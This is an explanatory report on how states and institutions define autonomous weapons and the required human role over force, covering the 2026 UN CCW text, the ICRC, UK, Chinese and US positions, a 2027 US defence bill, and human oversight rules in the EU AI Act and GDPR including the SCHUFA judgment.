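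Brazil raised a different problem, that circumstances can change after personnel choose a target. A homing missile reaches its target quickly, so the operator has a fair idea of what will be there. A munition that searches for hours or days might find the right vehicle parked outside a school. Brazil therefore wanted to exclude a system only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". This condition would have helped with the scattered tank formation in the previous section.

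The chair tried the wording "the moment of engagement", which satisfied few delegations. China said that passively triggered weapons had existed since the First World War and that their users could never know the moment in advance. Israel argued that the critical judgement is the choice of target, regardless of when the weapon acts on it. The United States suggested "timing of attack" and the United Kingdom "circumstances of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can determine circumstances such as the weather or the enemy's behaviour, and proposed that personnel should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose. It probably would, because a planner can take the circumstances into account at launch without knowing what they will be two days later. The chair's recorded explanation covers groups and classes of targets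 but not timing.

### The text of September 2026

Under paragraph 25 of the final report, a system can consist of one or more weapons, together with technological components that work with them. It must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it in "a way that results in loss of life", and must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The final report omits the December phrase about the execution of the tasks, so the distinction between preparation and intervention now depends more on subparagraph A.

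The states that wanted lethality in the definition got it, but the chair's recorded understanding weakens that requirement considerably. He stated that "is capable of" applies to the rest of the sentence, including the manner of engagement, and that what the system was designed for doesn't matter. A drone that could kill a person therefore counts even if its users only ever send it against empty trucks. An autonomous radar jammer presumably doesn't count, although the US directive covers it.

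The chair also said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". That is only partly true of his own text, because the second sentence of subparagraph A depends on what people do in a particular attack. The same drone can count as autonomous when its operator gives it a class of targets, but not when the operator picks one truck. The US directive has the same problem.

EJIL: Talk! dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says 128 countries agreed the text on Saturday. The chair had proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a way for diplomats to keep negotiating past a deadline, which may explain the difference.

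Nobody blocked the report, but Türkiye recorded several reservations. It regards paragraph 25 as purely descriptive, doesn't accept that the text creates any new legal obligation, and opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At around two o'clock on the last night, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

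Løvold favours a treaty and clearly regards this as a defeat. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding, and attributes this to opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia. Paragraph 25 therefore remains a working description with no rules attached, and states continue to use their own definitions.

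### Wider and narrower definitions

The ICRC's definition is wider than the UN text. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. This definition doesn't require the weapon to identify or kill anything, so a land mine arguably fits it. Even so, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

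British doctrine used to set a far higher threshold. A 2017 Ministry of Defence publication on unmanned aircraft, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would perceive its surroundings, weigh several courses of action and choose one that achieved its commander's aim. The publication classed a machine that followed set rules in response to its sensors as automated, however little anyone supervised it. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition of autonomy differed from those of other governments.

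The UK has since declined to adopt an official definition. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The focus is now on what people contribute rather than what the machine understands. At the 2026 session the British delegate said that humans exercise judgement and systems don't, which is hard to reconcile with the older idea of a weapon that understands intent.

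China set the highest threshold of all in a working paper for the group in April 2018. It listed five basic characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

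Few armies would want such a weapon, and the fourth characteristic would already make it unlawful, because the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate weapons. An old land mine has every characteristic on the list except the ability to learn, so it fits the list better than most modern drones do.

### One munition under six definitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an operator loads a profile for one model of tank, marks out a valley on the map, sets a limit of six hours and launches the munition. It will attack the first matching tank without further human approval, but the operator can call it back by radio. It recognises tanks by a fixed program and doesn't learn during the flight.

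| Definition | Is it autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | Yes | The operator set only the parameters of the target |
| UN text, September 2026 | Yes | The operator chose a class, and the munition chooses the tank |
| ICRC, 2021 | Yes | The user doesn't know which tank it will hit, or when |
| UK doctrine, 2017 | No | It matches a pattern and doesn't understand the commander's intent |
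| UK policy since 2022 | No classification | The policy asks whether human involvement suits the context |
| China, 2018 | No | The operator can recall it, it attacks only tanks, and it doesn't learn |

The munition is also autonomous under the US directive, since a model of tank isn't a specific target group. Removing the radio link wouldn't change any of these classifications. Without the link, the munition would meet China's third criterion until the six hours ran out, but it would still fail the fourth and fifth. But if the user chose one particular tank, the second sentence of subparagraph A would take the munition out of the UN category, at least if the choice of target is enough, as Israel argued. The ICRC's definition is harder to apply to that case, because the user would know the target but not the time or place of the strike.

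### Who wants a high threshold

A state can more easily accept a low threshold for calling a weapon autonomous if the rules attached to it are mild. The Pentagon can accept one in its own policy because its own officials review the weapons classed as autonomous and can approve them. A definition agreed in Geneva might one day lead to restrictions that other countries could invoke against the United States. This may be why the US delegation pressed for the definition to include lethality and for tighter wording on components.

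A government that sets a high threshold for autonomy can condemn autonomous weapons without giving any up. In April 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own criteria the ban would have had little effect on its arms industry. Under the 2017 doctrine, British ministers could similarly say they had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons while the armed forces continued to automate.

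Israel and Türkiye both make drones that wait for or hunt targets, so they have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined. Israel insists that the choice of target decides whether a weapon is autonomous, which would exclude a Harpy sent against one known radar, however long it circled. Türkiye asked that systems be allowed to finish their missions under jamming, which is when a drone most needs to act alone. Russia's position is harder to place on a single scale, because it wanted a wide definition of components and a narrow one of lethality. It then opposed negotiations altogether, so the threshold may matter less to it than avoiding binding rules.

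Norway argued for starting with a broad definition because negotiators could easily add exceptions later for weapons that worry nobody, such as the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles, but would struggle to bring back a weapon that the first version left out. Ukraine's delegate said that an instrument is only as effective as states' readiness to accept it, and several of the states with the most advanced weapons asked for a narrower text.

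## Human judgment and human control over force

An autonomous weapon picks its own target, but classifying it as autonomous doesn't specify what people must still contribute. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks may have spent a week or thirty seconds planning the mission. There are three competing phrases for the minimum human role. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many other states and most campaigners want "meaningful human control". Drafts in the UN talks combine the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrases differ mainly in when a person has to act and how much that person has to know about the particular attack.

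### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US phrase has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012, but the directive doesn't define it. The US delegation explained it most fully in an August 2018 working paper for the UN expert group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. The delegation rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", arguing that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

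The delegation also separated judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. It imagined an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, approving strikes by reflex whenever the machine recommends them.

Giving up some control can also help people do what they intend. Some American fighter jets have a safety system that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground and hands back the controls once the danger is over. The pilot isn't flying for those few seconds, but the system does what the pilot wants by avoiding a crash. The delegation made a similar point about the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. It can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so a crew trying to survive an attack has good reason to let it fire.

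On this view, people exercise judgment at several stages. Designers decide which sensor readings the weapon will treat as a tank. Senior officials authorise the weapon for certain missions, and commanders consider the terrain, the enemy and the likely presence of civilians before deploying it. Together these people may supply the appropriate level of judgment even if none of them is watching when the weapon fires.

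A practical reason to let the standard vary is that a rule loose enough for a ship's missile defences, where nobody has time to approve each shot, would be far too loose for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. "Appropriate" covers both cases, but makes it very hard to show that a commander has fallen short. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the restraint comes from the directive's more concrete rules on testing, training, and limits of time and area.

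### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of weapons, introduced the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy. The paper called for such control over "individual attacks", whereas a government could satisfy the US standard partly through decisions made years before a battle.

Later that year the group set out what this would involve. The operator and the people planning the attack would need information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system had suggested a specific object as a target. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to be accountable for the result. In 2016 the group added that the technology should be predictable,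 reliable and transparent, and that people should have the chance to intervene in time.

The word "meaningful" is there because Article 36 argued that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. The American working paper describes nearly the same operator, and both sides agree that such a person contributes almost nothing. The US delegation concluded that control is the wrong requirement, while Article 36 concluded that control has to meet a higher standard. Their underlying disagreement is about whether good judgment before an attack can make up for knowing little about the attack itself.

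Article 36's standard depends on what counts as one attack. If a munition may search a valley for six hours and destroy nine vehicles, a government could call the whole operation a single attack and the launch its one positive action. Control over individual attacks would then require little more than the US standard does. Article 36 argued against stretching the legal concept of an attack to cover ever larger areas and longer periods, but the wording of its standard alone doesn't prevent this.

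"Meaningful human control" is still the usual public phrase. It appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November that urged states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

### Judgement and control in the UN talks

The compromise phrase takes its flexibility from the American position and the word "control" from the other side. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this would not be enough to protect civilians or uphold international law. Varella works for a group that campaigns for a ban, but the delegations' objection seems sound, because a commander can act with good faith and care and still launch a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or stop.

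Some delegations opposed "control" because the word doesn't appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan replied that a safeguard should be judged by whether it deals with this century's problems, not by whether older treaties contain the same words. This is partly persuasive, since nobody needed a rule on controlling weapons that could not make choices.

The choice of word can also matter outside treaties. Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which says its AI won't "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's main policy, a directive, requires human judgment rather than human control, so on a literal reading it might never trigger the clause. A lawyer could answer that the directive's rules on operator controls amount to requiring human control, but OpenAI could have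 avoided the argument by using the directive's own term.

The chair's draft report of July 2026 kept "human judgement and control". The ICRC summarised its main safeguards in the working paper it submitted in August:

- Paragraph 32 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require.
- Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control, and gives four specific measures for putting this into practice.
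- Paragraphs 38 and 39 cover the weapon's whole life cycle. They require testing in realistic and variable environments, and functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets that are adequately predictable and reliable.
- Paragraph 39(c) adds that people must be able to trace and explain how the weapon operates.

The ICRC especially wanted to keep the detail in paragraph 36. The expert group had already agreed on some basic measures in its 2023 report. Under these, states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation, for example by making munitions destroy or deactivate themselves. They should also train and instruct the operators.

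The 2023 measures let a person control a weapon by restricting it in advance, and none requires anyone to approve a strike. This kind of control depends on the weapon behaving predictably. Suppose an operator limits a drone to tanks, but its software misidentifies combine harvesters as tanks when there is snow on the ground. The operator has set a limit but has no real control over what the drone attacks. For this reason, the ICRC considers the testing requirements essential to meaningful control.

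| | US: appropriate judgment | Article 36: meaningful control | UN drafts: judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Commanders and operators, after designers and officials have done their part | The operator and the people planning the attack | States, through the people who test, deploy and use the weapon |
| When | At any stage, often ending with activation | In each attack | Throughout the weapon's life, including its use |
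| With what knowledge | How the weapon behaves and what conditions to expect | The target area, the likely effects and why this object is a target | Enough to anticipate the weapon's effects |
| With what power | To choose whether, where and when to use it | To start the attack and have a chance to intervene in time | To limit the weapon's effects as the law requires |

### Judgment made before the attack

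The main objection to the US approach is that judgments made months earlier can't take account of facts that arise at the moment of attack. Suppose an army starts moving its troops in civilian buses. In March, engineers on the other side add that model of bus to a munition's list of targets. Lawyers approve the change in April. One morning in June, a commander sees soldiers boarding the buses and launches the munition, which will search the road for six hours. By the afternoon, the soldiers have left and the buses are carrying schoolchildren. Everyone may have judged well on what they knew, but nobody has considered whether to attack a bus carrying schoolchildren.

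This concern is legal as well as moral. Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This can become apparent only if someone is following the attack.

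American officials have a good reply to part of this, which is that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places the legal duties on people, not on weapons. People have always had to fulfil those duties before the weapon takes effect. A gunner can't call back a shell, and a ship's crew may launch a cruise missile an hour or more before it arrives. The commander has to judge in good faith, on the information available, how the situation is likely to develop, and shouldn't launch if that is too uncertain. The US position also doesn't rely only on the engineers' judgment in March, because the commander made a fresh decision in June.

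The reply shows that a person doesn't have to be watching at the moment of impact. But the comparison with a shell is imperfect because circumstances can change while a munition searches, as Brazil pointed out in Geneva, and because this munition itself picks where to strike. The directive's limits on time and area help only if the commander has guessed correctly how quickly circumstances will change.

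One way to deal with the gap is to shorten it, with a tighter time limit or a person who can still call off the attack. The other is to restrict the weapon to targets whose status rarely changes. The ICRC favours limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, which are much less likely than a bus to have become civilian by the time of the strike. Earlier versions of the UN text contained this restriction, but the July draft omitted it, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

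People are the hardest targets to judge in advance. Within seconds, a soldier can surrender or be wounded too badly to fight, and either makes it illegal to attack them. The ICRC says it can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't seriously risk breaking the law. It proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The July draft did not include this ban. The argument about timing supports the ICRC most strongly here, because no realistic limit on how long or over what area a weapon operates can rule out someone surrendering during that time.

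### Tracking and tracing

These standards specify who should do what, but not why that would amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from work on moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise. For example, someone who happily stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that the door is locked, couldn't have left. Staying was still their own doing, because it came from the way they respond to reasons. If control works like this, a system doesn't necessarily need a stop button to be under human control.

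Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware separate the people from the outcome. If there is a good reason not to attack, that reason should change how the system as a whole behaves.

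The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designed the system or interacts with it to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an air-defence gun on a warship fires at anything that approaches fast enough on a collision course, and the crew can only switch it on or off. The gun responds only to speed and direction. During a missile attack in the open ocean, these match the relevant reason for firing very well, because almost anything that approaches this way is attacking the ship. Near an airport they match it badly, because the object may be an airliner with two hundred passengers on board, and the gun cannot take that into account.

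But tracking applies to the whole system, including the crew. Although their switch is a crude control, if they know where the airliners are and turn the gun off in time, the system responds to a reason that the gun can't detect. So the same gun can pass the test in the ocean, pass near an airport with a well-informed crew, and fail there if the crew doesn't know where the airliners are.

During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing the practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The investigation concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Tracing would have been easy if the officer had the normal training, because he would have understood the gun and his responsibility for using it. Tracking failed because the gun couldn't distinguish the friendly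 plane from its target, so the plane's safety depended on the officer's timing.

A weapon can also track the relevant reasons while its crew fails the tracing condition. Suppose a newer gun reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners, but the crew has no idea how it works and leaves it on because someone told them to. The ship's captain or an engineer might still satisfy the tracing condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one suitable person somewhere in the chain. This seems too generous, because that person could be an engineer in another country while the people operating the gun don't understand it. A court would probably start with the people on the ship.

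The account also explains the bus example better than timing alone does. The commander decided early, but the more basic problem is that nothing in the system would respond to children replacing soldiers. A crew who watched the road and could recall the munition would fix that, and so, at least in principle, would software that reliably detected the change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can therefore count a fully autonomous weapon as under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and someone properly understands it. Article 36 could not accept this if nobody knew enough about the individual attack. The two sides disagree about whether control means getting the outcomes that good human reasons call for or requires a person to consider the attack.

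It is also unclear whose reasons count. A weapon that does exactly what a cruel commander wants responds to human reasons, but not to the moral ones that matter. The law of war supplies some of the relevant reasons, but lawyers disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so engineers have no agreed standard to test a weapon against. Tracking is most useful as a guide to testing. Testers can change one morally important fact at a time, such as who is on the bus, and check whether the behaviour of the crew and weapon together changes too.

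### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would put the US standard into law, as part of its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the base draft. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute the text to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association traces most of the wording to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial portions to one Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

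The text keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That is an odd phrase, because people usually exercise control and bear responsibility. It could mean that someone must have real authority over the weapon, or only that the military must be able to name someone to blame afterwards. The more specific requirements suggest the stronger meaning. Covered systems would have to:

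- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

If Congress applied the first two requirements strictly, they would go further than the directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. But the operator could still be looking elsewhere, as with the directive's operator-supervised weapons. The text would also need to make clear whether a self-destruct timer counts as a method of termination, because a drone under heavy jamming may have no other method.

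The records could prove more important than the supervision, because they would help investigators work out whether a weapon attacked the wrong object because of its software, its target list or the commander's instructions. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would write the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might struggle to do the job.

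One provision would completely ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It, at least, would identify both the act and who must decide on it. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but this provision wouldn't. A president could therefore personally decide to launch and still rely on software for the list of targets.

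The committee's text largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer probably overstate the effect of Kelly's amendment when they describe it as effectively overriding President Trump's June memorandum on faster deployment. They say it would prevent the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If enacted, the amendment would bind the Pentagon when it revises the directive, but the central standard would still be "appropriate" judgment, which has never required a person to approve each attack.

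The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it included his provision, citing the $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

The House passed its own bill that month by 216 votes to 212, without voting on the Senate committee's wording (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). To become law, that wording would have to remain in the bill after the two chambers negotiated, in a conference committee or informally, and then pass both. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared the bill passed by the House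 with the Senate committee's version, so the provisions on human judgment had apparently not reached a final conference text four months after the committee approved them.

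## Human oversight and automated decisions in EU law

European Union law has two main rules on human involvement when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit payment. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, whether or not those systems make the final decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing". Only the GDPR rule requires working out who decided, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a decision on a loan can be made before anyone at the bank opens the applicant's file.

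### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

Autonomy matters much less in the AI Act than in weapons policy. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which can influence physical or virtual environments. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may or may not keep adapting after deployment. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds only that the system must have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

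The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) show how little independence the definition requires. A system qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Only systems designed to run entirely by hand fail this test, so a pocket calculator would arguably pass.

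The inference requirement narrows the definition, so the Act can exclude a program that is more autonomous than one it covers. An old mechanical thermostat runs all winter without anyone's approval, but it isn't an AI system because it only follows a fixed rule. The guidelines also exclude ordinary spreadsheets, database searches, and a chess program that searches possible moves and rates positions by preset rules, although that program picks every move itself. A program that has learned from past hiring to suggest a candidate is an AI system, even if it then waits for a manager to agree.

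The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, titled its response *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). One unclear passage in the guidelines excludes from the definition systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Lenders have long built credit scores with logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a person's characteristics, so a lender could argue that the Act does not cover such scores at all. The argument is doubtful, because the passage is about optimisation and the same guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as a typical AI technique.

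The guidelines distinguish recommendations from decisions. A hiring system makes recommendations if a person evaluates its suggestions, but if the employer applies them automatically, "they become decisions". This distinction is close to the usual idea of a human in the loop, but it doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition, since a system that produces either kind of output can qualify.

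### High-risk systems and the exemption

The Act imposes few or no obligations for most AI systems. Its demanding rules, including the one on human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas and includes selecting job applicants, assessing eligibility for public benefits and establishing a person's credit score. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, defines its intended purpose. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority.

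The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and so has no effect on whether it falls under Annex III. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by adding an approval button. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for risky systems, not as evidence that a system is harmless. Under the US weapons directive, by contrast, a drone that waits for an operator to select its target counts as semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review.

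The Act does exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Article 6 gives four grounds for this, and a provider needs only one:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as a finished draft.
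- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files.

The draft guidelines apply these grounds narrowly. Visa office software is exempt if it only scans applications, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it loses the exemption, because those labels are judgements that could affect what the official reads. Software that looks up the relevant law for a benefits office can also be exempt, but software that recommends what to do with a particular claim is high-risk. The Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing "a decisive role", even though the official is free to reject it.

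The system would still be high-risk even if an official rejected every recommendation. That seems reasonable, because the provider has to classify the system before selling it, when nobody knows how officials will behave. The quality of a person's review affects the classification mainly under the exemption for systems that detect decision-making patterns. The European Commission interprets "proper" review under this exemption as meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must reconsider what went into the original assessment as well as the software's result.

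A system cannot be exempted on any of the four grounds if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. Personal credit scoring always involves profiling. So does checking whether recruiters' decisions are consistent, if the tool also evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics. The exemption is therefore mostly useful for software that handles documents.

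Providers assess their own systems, though they must document the assessment and show it to the authorities on request. This gives them a reason to conclude that their product hardly influences anyone, even though their sales staff may be telling customers the opposite. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional and sales materials, so regulators can use these as evidence. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

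### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

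- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- choose not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

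Having these abilities doesn't oblige anyone to approve each output. A human on the loop is enough for most systems, and the power to "reverse" an output suggests that a person may sometimes step in only afterwards. Still, Article 14 requires more than the Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires only that operators be able to end an engagement. A stop button alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because the person overseeing the system must also have some understanding of what it is doing.

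The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and the system's logs can serve as the record of both checks. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, though seeing it could make the second check much less useful.

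EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the main uses of the technology, and mistakes in them are among the most serious because a false match can lead to an arrest.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing internal governance rules. Police who run face recognition on recorded footage may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output",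 a limit closer to the GDPR's.

The requirement of authority matters because an employee who can override the system has little authority if a manager reverses every override. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum workload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could train its overseers well and then give them three hundred cases a day. A court might decide that they lacked the "necessary support", although this isn't explicit in the article.

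### Military uses and dates

None of this applies to the weapons in the previous sections. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act does apply when police use an army's image-recognition system for ordinary law enforcement.

The oversight rules don't yet apply to civilian systems either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.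 The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will generally come under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore keep using a scoring system from 2026 well into the 2030s without Article 14 applying to it, as long as the system's design didn't change significantly.

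### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

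There are three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Human involvement can then happen after the decision, as a kind of appeal.

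The word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, as the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the article by paying someone to click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends refusal. The applicant would then lose the article's protection and gain nothing from having a human in the loop.

### The SCHUFA judgment

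SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks and other businesses a score for each consumer. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely the consumer is to do something, such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong.

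SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

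The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the second condition was easily met. On the third, the German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

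The Court therefore concluded that creating the score counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, OQ couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision to explain. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

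The Court applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no human took part, so it didn't have to determine how carefully bank employees read the files. The automated decision has already happened by the time an employee sees the score. This prevents a bank from avoiding the rule on automated decisions by paying someone to click "refuse", but it also means that careful review doesn't make the score any less automated. Careful review matters only because it may reduce how strongly the bank relies on the score.

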